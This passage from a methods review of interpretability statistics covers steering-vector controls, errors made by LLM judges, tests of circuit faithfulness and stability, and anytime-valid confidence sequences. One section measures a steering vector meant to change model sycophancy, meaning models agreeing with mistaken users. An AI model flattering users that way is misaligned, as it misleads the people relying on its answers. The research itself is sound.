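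They also ran positive controls, which are interventions that should pass. A vector that steered the model from English into French, an easily recognised change, passed the complete test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector for making text less toxic passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. The three passing results all failed a conservative check that allowed small departures from the test's randomisation assumption.

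These controls were compared with a different set of shuffled directions from the one that the sycophancy vector did not outperform. In the controls' set, each block of 16 pairs had exactly eight positive and eight negative signs, which cancels any component that all the pairs share equally. The shuffled directions should therefore resemble the original less and be easier to outperform. The argument that makes permutation p-values exact also does not apply, because the original labelling, with every sign positive, is not one of the balanced shuffles. The controls show that a strong effect can pass a test of this general design, but they do not show that it could have passed the test used for sycophancy.

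### When the average control does nothing

Raj (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about steering vectors in *How Far Can You Steer?*. The study covered seven behaviours in four models and kept 109 combinations of vector, layer and strength. On held-out questions, the vectors shifted the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average. The average shift was below 0.005 for each of three controls: random directions of equal length, shuffled labels, and random directions matched by KL divergence.

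Individual control directions can have large effects even when their average effect is near zero. A shuffled direction is as likely to point partly against the steering vector as partly along it, so these effects can cancel. Raj's average also combines attempts to raise a behaviour with attempts to lower it. If every random direction made a model less sycophantic, that would count as a success when the goal was to lower sycophancy and a failure when the goal was to raise it.

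The spread of the controls is more informative. The steering vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile for equal-length directions in 105 of 109 cases, for KL-matched directions in 92, and for shuffled directions in only 79. This fits Luo and colleagues' finding that shuffled directions are the hardest to beat. Raj presents the percentiles as descriptive because each control had only 20 directions.

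A single random direction can have a substantial effect. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered OLMo-3.1-32B as it wrote stories, using the direction of a probe for "social" events, which change relations between characters. At the highest strength, adding the direction raised the share of social events by 26.1 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 32.7. A random direction perpendicular to the probe's lowered the share by 7.8 points (95% interval 2.7 to 12.9).

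The steering effect was several times larger than the effect of a random direction, but Jung and colleagues tested only one random direction. With 100 stories per condition, they could estimate that direction's effect fairly precisely, but not how much the effect varies across random directions.

Steering toward social events also affected other kinds of events. At the highest strength, the share of events that changed a character's inner state fell by 16.1 points, and the share that changed the outside world fell by 24.5 points. An event could count in several categories, so a rise in one category did not require a fall in the others.

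### Dose-response curves and sign reversal

A dose-response curve plots the effect against the steering strength c, showing whether the effect grows steadily or appears only when c is so large that the model breaks down. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the intended trait first increased with c, then peaked and declined, while the answers became less coherent and relevant throughout. A researcher who tested only one strength could have found success or failure, depending on which one they chose.

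The effect of a random direction also varies with steering strength, so controls need their own curves of effect against strength. *Playing Devil's Advocate* plots ten random vectors alongside the steering vectors at every strength. Summarising a curve in one number is risky. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) notes that a slope fitted across strengths agrees with a ratio measured at one strength only if the effect is proportional to strength, which was not the case in its data.

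It also helps to compare the size of a steering vector with the activation changes that occur in ordinary use. Shih and colleagues found that their vectors were 77 times as long as the natural change for the Qwen task and 26 times as long for the Llama task. When they shrank the vectors to natural size, the effect largely disappeared. A vector can control a behaviour without reproducing the activation that normally accompanies it.

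Reversing the steering vector v is an easy way to test whether its direction matters. If E(c) is the effect of adding cv, then [E(c) − E(−c)]/2 is the part of the effect that changes sign when the vector is reversed, and [E(c) + E(−c)]/2 is the part that stays the same. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* tested a direction for dishonesty this way, and the table compares it with two other studies.

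| Experiment | Vector added | Vector reversed | Part that changes sign | Shared part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, Qwen3-14B (score) | +4.23 | −3.90 | 4.07 | +0.17 |
| Jung and colleagues, OLMo (points) | +26.1 | −32.7 | 29.4 | −3.3 |
| Jung and colleagues, Gemma pilot (points) | −11.7 | −13.9 | 1.1 | −12.8 |
| *Linear Separability*, Llama-3.1-8B (points) | +26.7 | +25.0 | 0.8 | +25.8 |

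The first two effects depend almost entirely on the sign of the steering. In the Gemma pilot, positive and negative steering both lowered the share of social events, and 51 of the 60 steered stories had degenerated. In the Llama experiment, both raised the rate of incorrect answers by about 25 points. That is well beyond the sampling error with 60 answers per condition, but most of the steered answers the researcher inspected were meaningless repetition. The direction clearly affected the output, but there is no evidence that it controlled honesty.

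### Effects with the right sign and the wrong cause

A vector can pass all of these tests and still represent the wrong concept. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from multiple-choice questions about social norms in which A always meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then kept the vectors fixed and changed which letter stood for which answer.

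With the original letters, the vectors shifted the model's preference toward the intended answer by 4.63, after subtracting the effect of equal-length random directions. When A meant "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal", the shift toward the original letter was still 3.00, while the shift toward the intended meaning was −0.33. In all five rearrangements of the letters, the vectors shifted the model's preference more toward the original letter than toward the intended meaning.

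Random directions would not reveal this problem, because they are not biased towards the letter C. Reversing the vector would not reveal it either, because the reversed vector would be biased towards a different letter. The result differed on another data set, about social judgements, where the effect followed the meaning more than the letter.

For sycophancy, the corresponding test varies whether the user is right. Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user asserted something false and one in which the user was correct. They tested two models with two scoring methods. In all four combinations, steering raised the score for correcting a mistaken user. In three of them, it also lowered the score for the right answer when the user was correct, as would be expected if the vector made the model disagree with everyone. In the fourth, the higher score did not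 bring higher accuracy, since the model correctly answered 51 of the 64 mistaken users without steering and 50 with it.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Multiple-choice scores may not predict what a model writes freely. Gao and colleagues found that a published steering vector for refusal had a large effect on multiple-choice questions but no detectable effect on written answers. Researchers often use another language model to score thousands of written answers, and that model's scoring mistakes become measurement error.

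Let θ be the true share of answers with the behaviour. The judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the probability that it recognises the behaviour when it is present. Its specificity, q₀, is the probability that it correctly reports its absence. The share of answers that the judge marks as having the behaviour is then

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

If the judge is equally accurate on steered and unsteered answers, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by J = q₁ + q₀ − 1. With q₁ = 0.8 and q₀ = 0.9, J is 0.7, so a true rise from 50% to 70% appears as a rise from 45% to 59%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating q₁ and q₀ from answers that people have labelled, then solving for θ:

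θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

For the steered answers, this gives (0.59 − 0.1)/0.7 = 0.7, the true value. When J is small, the formula greatly magnifies any error in p.

Steering can also change how accurate the judge is, since steered answers may be odd or repetitive. Suppose the judge's specificity is 0.9 on ordinary answers but 0.7 on steered ones. If the true rate drops from 50% to 45%, the judge's rate rises from 45% to 52.5%, so steering appears to increase the rate when it actually reduces it. Researchers can fix this by having people label samples of both steered and unsteered answers, then correcting each group separately.

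Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal when comparing two models on benchmark questions. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Applying one model's correction to both can make the better model appear worse, with a confidence interval that excludes the true value.

Steering studies differ in how well they check their judges. Gao and colleagues compared a panel of three judges with human scores on 180 responses covering every steering strength they used, and found a correlation of 0.93. Jung and colleagues validated their automatic annotator on 30 ordinary stories but not on steered ones. Raj did not compare the judge with people.

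Luo and colleagues had three people rate 1,368 answers. Their judge's macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives every category equal weight, was 0.56, well below the minimum of 0.80 they had set in advance. They therefore based their conclusions about written answers on the human ratings alone. In DeepSeek, steering raised the share of factually correct answers to mistaken users by 17 percentage points and did not reduce it for users who were right. DeepSeek's multiple-choice scores had suggested that the vector merely made the model disagree more. In Qwen, the gain for mistaken users was 1.6 points, which was not significant.

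## Is a proposed circuit better than a random one, and is it stable?

Researchers who propose a circuit for a task imply that the rest of the network contributes little to the task. A circuit's components are usually attention heads and MLP layers. An MLP layer processes each position in the text separately. An edge carries one component's output to a later component. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, so there are far too many possible circuits to check every one.

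The most studied circuit, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2023, performs indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary".

### What replaces the rest of the network

To score a circuit, researchers leave it intact, ablate everything else and compare the output with the full network's. Wang and colleagues used the gap between the network's scores for the right name and the wrong one:

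faithfulness = (gap with the circuit alone / gap with the full network) × 100%

If the gap is 4 for the full network and 3.5 for the circuit alone, the faithfulness is 87.5%.

The circuit still needs some input from the ablated parts. Setting their activations to zero removes all their information. Replacing them with their averages over many similar prompts removes only what varies among those prompts. Resampling replaces them with activations from a corrupted prompt, such as one with different names. Researchers can also corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key words.

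Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, showed that the way a prompt is corrupted affects which components look important. They ran a network on a corrupted prompt, restored one component's original activation at a time, and measured how far this recovered the correct answer. On the indirect-object task, adding noise picked out different heads than swapping names did. Noise also seemed to disrupt the network itself. Certain heads normally gave 0.58 of their attention to the correct name, but with noise they gave 0.26 to that name and 0.21 to the other. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping words where possible.

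They also found that a component can go undetected because of the metric. One head in GPT-2 small lowers the correct name's score. After they swapped the names, the correct name's probability averaged only 0.03, so no head could lower that average by more than 0.03. This head lowered it by 0.022, less than the 0.027 needed for detection. They did detect the head when they measured the gap between the two names' scores, which has no lower limit.

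Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored the indirect-object circuit, which originally scored 87%. They varied whether they ablated whole components or single edges, whether they replaced activations with averages or resampled values, and whether they distinguished between positions in the sentence. Some combinations scored above 100% and others below zero. The combination closest to the original hypothesis had a median score well above 100%, so the circuit usually favoured the right name more strongly than the full network did.

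The score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the full network's gap is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's gaps are 3 and 1. Averaging the gaps first gives 2/2.05, or about 98%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average about 538%. Miller and colleagues found single prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and worried that the circuit was faithful only on average. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that such extremes are mostly harmless, because they tend to occur where the full network's gap is small. Small gaps explain the outliers better than they explain the wide spread among ordinary prompts.

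Researchers also have to choose how much of each component to keep. Some keep all the outgoing edges of any component with at least one edge in the circuit. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the edges in the circuit.

Some of these choices have a right answer. For example, a circuit defined as a set of edges should be tested by ablating edges. Other choices change what the circuit is supposed to do. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that computes what share of the characters so far are "x". Its builders compiled it from a known program, so they know what every edge does. One edge carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Resampling replaces that information with an identical copy, so the circuit works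 without the edge, but setting the edge to zero destroys the information, so the circuit must include it. The correct circuit for this task therefore depends on which ablation is chosen.

### Five tests for a circuit

Even with a fixed scoring method, a faithfulness of 87% is hard to interpret without a baseline. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) propose five tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. The first three check whether a circuit is ideal, and the last two compare it with random circuits.

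| Test | Null hypothesis | Statistic | The circuit passes if the null is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full network on 40% to 60% of inputs | How far the observed share is from 50% | Retained |
| Independence | After the circuit's removal, the network's scores are unrelated to its original scores | A measure of dependence, compared with its values after shuffling | Retained |
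| Minimality | Removing this edge matters more than removing at least 90% of irrelevant edges | Share of irrelevant edges that matter less | Retained for every edge |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits | Share of random circuits that are less faithful | Rejected |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90% of the time | Share of random circuits whose removal does less damage | Rejected |

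The minimality test needs examples of irrelevant edges, but nobody knows in advance which edges are irrelevant. Shi and colleagues therefore add a random path to the circuit, assume that it does nothing useful, and measure how much the score changes when they remove one of the new edges.

The equivalence test is looser than its name suggests because it counts only how often the circuit scores higher than the network, not by how much. A circuit would pass if it scored far higher than the network on half the inputs and far lower on the other half, but it would fail if it scored slightly lower on every input.

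Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six published circuits. Two are in compiled transformers. Two others, the induction and docstring circuits, are in small transformers with only attention layers. The induction circuit continues a phrase that appeared earlier in the text, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a program's documentation. The last two, the indirect-object and greater-than circuits, are in GPT-2 small. The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

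| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The docstring circuit may not have passed the minimality test. The paper's main text reports a pass, but an appendix lists the circuit as a failure because fewer than half of its edges differed significantly from the irrelevant ones.

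None of the four circuits discovered in trained networks came close to passing the equivalence test. The indirect-object circuit outscored the full network on 24% of inputs, and the others did so on 3% to 10%.

The minimality failures were also large. Shi and colleagues removed edges one at a time, starting with the least important. The greater-than circuit was just as faithful without about half of its edges, as was the indirect-object circuit without about a fifth.

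### Passing for lack of data

A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when they fail to reject the null hypothesis, so a small sample makes it more likely to pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often a flawed circuit would pass these two tests.

Suppose a circuit truly outscores the network on 24% of inputs. It would pass the equivalence test about 73% of the time with ten independent inputs, but only about 4% of the time with 100.

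Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends making a meaningful difference the null hypothesis, as described earlier for ablations that seem to do nothing. Researchers would then have to show that the circuit's share of wins lies between 40% and 60%. This would take about 70 inputs even if the circuit won exactly half the time.

The independence test can also be too strict. It allows no margin, so with enough data even a trace of dependence makes a circuit fail. The greater-than circuit failed with a measured dependence that rounds to 0.000, while the induction circuit passed with 0.001. The indirect-object and docstring circuits also had 0.001, but both failed with p = 0.01. These values are only roughly comparable across tasks, because the measure depends on how the scores are distributed. The induction data set had only 40 text sequences, so that circuit may have passed because the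 test had little power.

The minimality test also favours the circuit when the evidence is weak, because it flags an edge only if there is strong evidence that the edge is unnecessary. The Bonferroni correction for testing many edges raises that threshold further, so the failures in the table are more convincing than the passes.

### Choosing the random circuits

A circuit passes the sufficiency and partial necessity tests only if there is significant evidence that it beats random circuits. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits for each comparison. A circuit has to beat at least 96 of them to show, at the 0.05 level, that it beats more than 90% of random circuits in general.

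Each random circuit was built by adding random paths between the network's input and output until the circuit reached a chosen size. That size largely determines how hard the test is, because larger random circuits contain more of the edges that matter and are harder to beat. Beating random circuits of the same size as the proposed circuit shows only that an arbitrary selection of that many edges would not do as well.

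The induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 30% of the network's edges, and the indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90%. The 90% result is less impressive than it sounds, because a random circuit of that size may still lack edges the task needs. If a task needs 50 particular edges and a random circuit includes each with probability 0.9, it includes all 50 only about 0.5% of the time.

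The result of the partial necessity test also depends on where the random circuits are drawn from. When Shi and colleagues drew them from the edges outside the proposed circuit, all four discovered circuits passed. That version is easy to pass because the random circuits contain none of the edges the researchers had already identified as important. When they drew random circuits of the same size from the whole network, the docstring circuit failed.

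Oddly, for the two circuits in GPT-2 small, ablating the entire network with resampling did less damage than ablating only the circuit. This is probably because ablating everything amounts to running the network on the corrupted prompt, while ablating only the circuit mixes activations from two different prompts. The pattern disappeared when the researchers set activations to zero instead. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

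A circuit can outperform random ones even if a second search would find a different circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, in which a model is given a sequence such as "A B C D", then other words, then "A B C", and has to produce "D". Every circuit outperformed 100 random sets of edges of the same size, but circuits from the same model and the same kind of data overlapped only partly.

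The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 60, the index is 60/140, or 0.43. The average index was 0.80 for the smallest model tested and 0.39 for the largest. For two random 200-edge circuits in GPT-2 small, it would be about 0.003.

### Repeating the search

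Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate and ask how much it varies. They studied EAP-IG, a popular method for finding circuits. Measuring the effect of every edge exactly would take two runs per edge, or about 65,000 runs of GPT-2 small for each prompt. EAP-IG approximates the effects instead:

1. For each edge, calculate how much its activation changes between the corrupted prompt and the original.
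2. Multiply that change by the average gradient, which is how sensitive the output is to the activation, at several steps between the two prompts.
3. Average the results over all the prompts.
4. Keep the edges with the largest effects.

They applied it to GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using the indirect-object, greater-than and subject-verb agreement tasks. They varied the data by drawing 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts, generating new data sets with the same program, and paraphrasing the prompts. They also measured each circuit's error, which is how often its answer differs from the full network's.

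Their published averages for paraphrasing leave out the agreement task, so they are not directly comparable with the others. These are the averages for the five combinations of model and task that appear in all three experiments:

| Change to the data | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New data sets | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

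The first two rows differ more than expected. A bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing new data of the same size, so the circuits should vary about as much in both cases. The data sets may have differed in size or in some other way, so the bootstrap result may exaggerate how unstable circuits are when data is plentiful.

The agreement task shows that circuits can be stable without being faithful. On new data sets, the method found much the same circuit for Llama-3.2-1B (mean Jaccard index 0.80), but the circuits' answers differed from the full network's 77% of the time.

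Méloux and colleagues trace the instability to the effects of single edges. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was often about half its mean. The standard deviation of estimates from EAP, a simpler version of the method, often exceeded their mean. This variation doesn't necessarily make a circuit unstable, because the method averages over prompts. With 1,000 independent prompts and a standard deviation equal to the mean, the standard error is about 3% of the mean. But if many edges have effects close to the cutoff, even a small error can change which edges the method keeps.

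### Changing the settings

The circuit also depends on the search settings. Méloux and colleagues compared seven versions of the method on the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama. One version found a circuit of 28 edges and another found one of 10. The two circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.086 but almost equal circuit errors, 0.19 and 0.20, so several circuits may fit the behaviour about equally well. Results for the indirect-object task are harder to interpret because all of those circuits had errors of at least 0.69, and they had only 3 to 12 edges, so one or two edges could change the index a great deal.

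Mahale tried far more combinations on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, taking every setting from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. Part of this low overlap is due to size, since about 60% of the circuits had either 10 edges or 10,000, and a circuit of 10 edges cannot have a Jaccard index above 0.001 with one of 10,000. But the circuits also differed in location, with about 48% mainly in early layers and 44% mainly in late ones.

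Mahale turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers it used and how many components it had, then compared the statements for pairs of circuits. Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed for 27% of discovered pairs and 42% of random pairs, so the discovered circuits were more consistent than chance. Comparing circuits of all sizes together reversed the result, with 73% of discovered pairs differing and 68% of random pairs with the same mix of sizes. That comparison was misleading because a random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches every component, so its statement is always the same.

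### What to report, and how to reduce the variation

Méloux and colleagues recommend rerunning the search on at least 100 bootstrap samples and reporting the average Jaccard index, along with how much the circuit error varies. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the index is above 0.8. Of their eight combinations of model and task, only the agreement task in GPT-2 small met that standard, with every sample giving the same circuit. They also recommend justifying the settings, testing others, and checking how the circuit changes with the type and strength of the corruption.

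Wu and colleagues reply that better estimates can remove some of the variation. EAP-IG gives the gradient at every step equal weight, even if most of the change in the activation happens in one step. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by how much the activation changes in that step. Suppose an activation rises by 0.9 in the first of two steps and by 0.1 in the second, and the gradients are 1 and 5. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient and estimates the effect as 1 × 3 = 3, while CEAP estimates it as 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. On repeated samples of 1,000 prompts, circuits from CEAP overlapped about as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more, with similar faithfulness.

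Wu and colleagues argue that some variation between circuits is real, because a network may use different circuits for different wordings of the same task. When they found a separate circuit for each prompt on the agreement task in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Méloux and colleagues found that circuits were fairly stable under paraphrasing, but they did not paraphrase the prompts for this task. If Wu and colleagues are right, averaging over many templates can produce a circuit that doesn't accurately describe how the network handles any of them.

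Another approach is to keep only the parts of a circuit that keep reappearing. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, repeatedly delete a random share of the prompts and rerun the search. They include an edge if it appears in more than a fraction τ of the runs, exclude it if it is absent from more than τ of them, and otherwise make no decision. They prove that, with high confidence, the decisions they do make would stay the same after any r additions, deletions or substitutions in the data, where

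r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(probability of deleting each prompt), rounded down

With τ = 0.95, r is 5 at a deletion probability of 0.9 and 0 at a deletion probability of 0.5. The guarantee therefore requires searches that use only a small part of the data. On language tasks in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate. The guarantee covers only a few changes to the prompts. A different ablation, metric or search method could still produce a different circuit.

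## How many interventions are enough, and when may one stop?

A circuit's average score on 200 prompts would differ somewhat from its average on another 200. A researcher has to decide how many interventions to run, and may be tempted to stop as soon as the score looks good.

### The quantity being estimated

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats an intervention score as an estimate of a single number:

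θ = average of Y(x, i) over inputs x drawn from D and interventions i drawn from Π

Y is a score between 0 and 1. The researcher has to state both distributions, D and Π. For a circuit on the indirect-object task, D might be sentence templates filled with random names. Π might be a single intervention that runs the model on a corrupted prompt but restores the circuit's heads to their original activations. The corruption reduces the gap between the two names' scores, and Y is the share of that loss that the restoration recovers.

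That share can be negative or far above 100%, so Asiaee sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. This removes the very large percentages that Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found on single prompts, but it also hides overshooting, because a circuit that recovers 300% on every prompt gets the same θ = 1 as one that recovers 100%.

If the researcher draws n independent pairs of input and intervention, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval that contains θ with probability at least 1 − α:

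average score ± √(log(2/α) / 2n)

To get a half-width of ε, the researcher needs n = log(2/α) / (2ε²) interventions. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, this is 3.69/0.005, or 738. A half-width of 0.025 takes four times as many.

The normal approximation requires at most 385 interventions for a half-width of 0.05, but it is unreliable when nearly all the scores are the same. Hoeffding's interval requires 738 interventions and holds for every n and every distribution of scores between 0 and 1. Both counts are valid only for independent draws, so 738 interventions on the same 50 prompts would give a less precise estimate than 738 independent ones.

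### Why checking early breaks the guarantee

Hoeffding's interval also assumes that the researcher chose n before seeing any results. Suppose the researcher instead computes the interval after every ten interventions and stops when its lower end passes 0.90. At any one check, the interval has at most a 5% chance of missing θ. But an interval that contains θ after 200 interventions may miss it after 400, so every check adds to the chance of at least one miss. Stopping at the first good result also selects for the misses that favour the claim, which are those where the whole interval lies above θ.

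Repeating an ordinary significance test after doubling the data raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 8%. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated a survey in which nothing had any effect, and tested for an effect after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. The test was significant at some point in about 35% of the simulations. If testing continues indefinitely, the rate reaches 100%, as *Always Valid Inference* (2015) points out, because random fluctuations, measured in standard errors, eventually exceed any fixed limit.

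A few planned checks widen the confidence interval only modestly. A researcher who names ten checkpoints in advance can apply a Bonferroni correction and use α = 0.005 at each. At 738 interventions, this increases the half-width from 0.050 to 0.064.

### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence allows any number of unplanned checks. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, and the probability that all of them contain θ is at least 1 − α. The researcher can stop at any time for any reason, because the guarantee covers whichever interval is current.

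Asiaee's simplest version extends the Bonferroni correction to infinitely many checks. The interval after n interventions uses an error allowance of

α_n = 6α / (π²n²)

Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the allowances add up to α. By the 738th intervention, the allowance is about 0.00000006 and the half-width is about 0.11, more than twice that of the fixed-sample interval. Reaching a half-width of 0.05 takes 4,172 interventions.

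Much of this extra width comes from treating each check as a separate test, even though the intervals after 738 and 739 interventions use almost the same data. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) derive tighter sequences in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*. One of their formulas gives a half-width of about 0.076 at 738 interventions. Another sequence is at most twice as wide as the usual normal interval over five orders of magnitude in sample size.

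### Betting against a hypothesis

These formulas use only the range of the scores, so their intervals are just as wide when every score is 1 as when half are 0. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) introduced confidence sequences that are narrower when the scores vary less, and Asiaee applies them to interventions.

For each candidate value m of the true average, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that m is wrong. After each score Y, the gambler's capital is multiplied by

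1 + λ(Y − m)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen from earlier scores only. If m is the true average, this factor averages 1, so the gambler cannot expect a profit. Ville's inequality then limits the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α to at most α. With α = 0.05, the researcher rejects every m for which the capital reaches 20, and the remaining values form the interval.

Suppose every score is 1 and the researcher wants to rule out m = 0.90. With λ = 0.5, the largest bet Asiaee allows, each score multiplies the capital by 1.05, so the capital passes 20 after 62 scores. Asiaee's version, which starts with a bet of zero, took 64 scores when comparing a network with an identical copy of itself, while the simple sequence took 889. To rule out 0.95, Asiaee's version needed 125 scores and the simple sequence needed 4,172.

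The comparison makes betting look more efficient than it is, because the simple sequence is a weak baseline. A researcher who had committed to exactly 29 interventions could have ruled out 0.90 with an ordinary one-sided binomial test if all 29 scores were 1. Betting needs 35 more, for a total of 64, mostly because it lets the researcher stop at any time.

### E-values

The gambler's capital is an e-value. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines an e-value as a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. Large e-values are evidence against the null hypothesis. Rejecting it when the e-value is at least 1/α gives a false positive rate of at most α, and the reciprocal of an e-value is a valid p-value.

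A likelihood ratio is the standard example of an e-value. Suppose the null hypothesis is that patching a set of attention heads produces the predicted answer 90% of the time, and the alternative is 97%. Each success multiplies the e-value by 0.97/0.90, or about 1.08, and each failure multiplies it by 0.03/0.10, or 0.3. Sixty successes and one failure give an e-value of about 27, which is enough to reject the null hypothesis at α = 0.05.

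E-values are also easy to combine. If one team gets an e-value of 6, and a second team collects new data because of that result and gets 4, multiplying them gives a combined e-value of 24. Combining p-values this way is harder, because the second study might not exist if the first had been less promising.

Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) warn in *E-values as statistical evidence* that a small e-value is not necessarily evidence for the null hypothesis, since a gambler who never bets always ends with 1. They also warn that a statistic that is a valid e-value at each fixed sample size may not allow early stopping. A running product of bets does allow it, provided that each bet is fair given everything seen before it.

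Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* uses e-values to test whether SAE features are causally necessary. Each feature's e-value grows as paired ablations supply evidence. The e-BH procedure then selects the k features with the highest e-values, where k is the largest number for which all k e-values are at least m/(kq), m is the number of features, and q is the target false discovery rate (FDR). With 1,000 features and a target of 0.1, for example, selecting 50 features requires each to have an e-value of at least 200. The e-BH procedure controls the FDR however the features depend on one another, which the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does not guarantee.

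### Tests on digit images and GPT-2

Asiaee trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then simplified it by keeping 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 units in one layer. To compare the simplified network with the original, he swapped activations between two images in both networks and checked whether the networks' predictions still agreed. He swapped each retained unit's activation with probability p.

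With p = 0.5 and 5,000 interventions, the simple sequence had a half-width of 0.046. The best simplified network agreed with the original 68.9% of the time, so none came close to 90%. Some differences between methods were too small to support a ranking. With 128 units, for example, keeping those with the highest variance gave 49.3% agreement and merging units gave 48.3%.

With 256 units, Asiaee compared merging with random removal on the same swaps. The difference was 3.3 percentage points, with a margin of ±6.7 under the simple sequence and ±1.6 under the betting sequence, so only the betting interval excludes zero. A researcher should choose the type of sequence in advance, because picking whichever one excludes zero can raise the error rate to as much as 10%.

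The choice of p mattered far more than the choice of sequence. The 256-unit network with merged units agreed with the original 98.4% of the time at p = 0.1, compared with 55.9% at p = 0.5. At this lower p, the betting sequence established at least 90% agreement after 93 interventions, and the simple sequence did so after 1,219.

Asiaee also tested five circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, with up to 2,000 interventions each:

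| Attention heads in circuit | Average recovery | Interventions to establish 0.90 | Interventions to establish 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

These counts are for the betting intervals. The simple sequence could not establish 0.95 for any of the circuits. After 2,000 interventions its half-width was about 0.070, compared with about 0.005 for the betting intervals. Even the betting intervals for the circuits with 9, 11 and 13 heads overlap almost completely, so they give no reason to prefer the larger circuits. A comparison on the same prompts might still reveal a difference between them.

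Asiaee also checked the 95% betting interval after every ten interventions and stopped the first time it excluded a chosen value. The interval contained the true value in 96.6% of 500 runs.

### Hunting for failures

After seeing a few failures, a researcher may want to try more interventions like them. An ordinary average would then describe the interventions the researcher chose, not the distribution Π in the original claim. Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying each score by

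w = (probability of the intervention under Π) / (probability with which the researcher drew it)

Suppose 95% of interventions under Π are of a common kind that fails 2% of the time, and 5% are of a rare kind that fails 40% of the time. The true failure rate is 3.9%. If the researcher draws both kinds equally often, the unweighted failure rate is 21%. To correct this, the researcher weights each kind by its share under Π divided by its share of the draws, which gives 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 for the common kind and 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 for the rare kind. The weighted failure rate is then 0.5 × 0.02 × 1.9 + 0.5 × 0.40 × 0.1 = 3.9%, the same as the true rate.

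The researcher can change the sampling probabilities at any time, but must fix them before seeing the next score. Very large weights would make the estimate unstable, so Asiaee draws at least a fixed share of interventions from Π itself. If that share is 70%, no weight can exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

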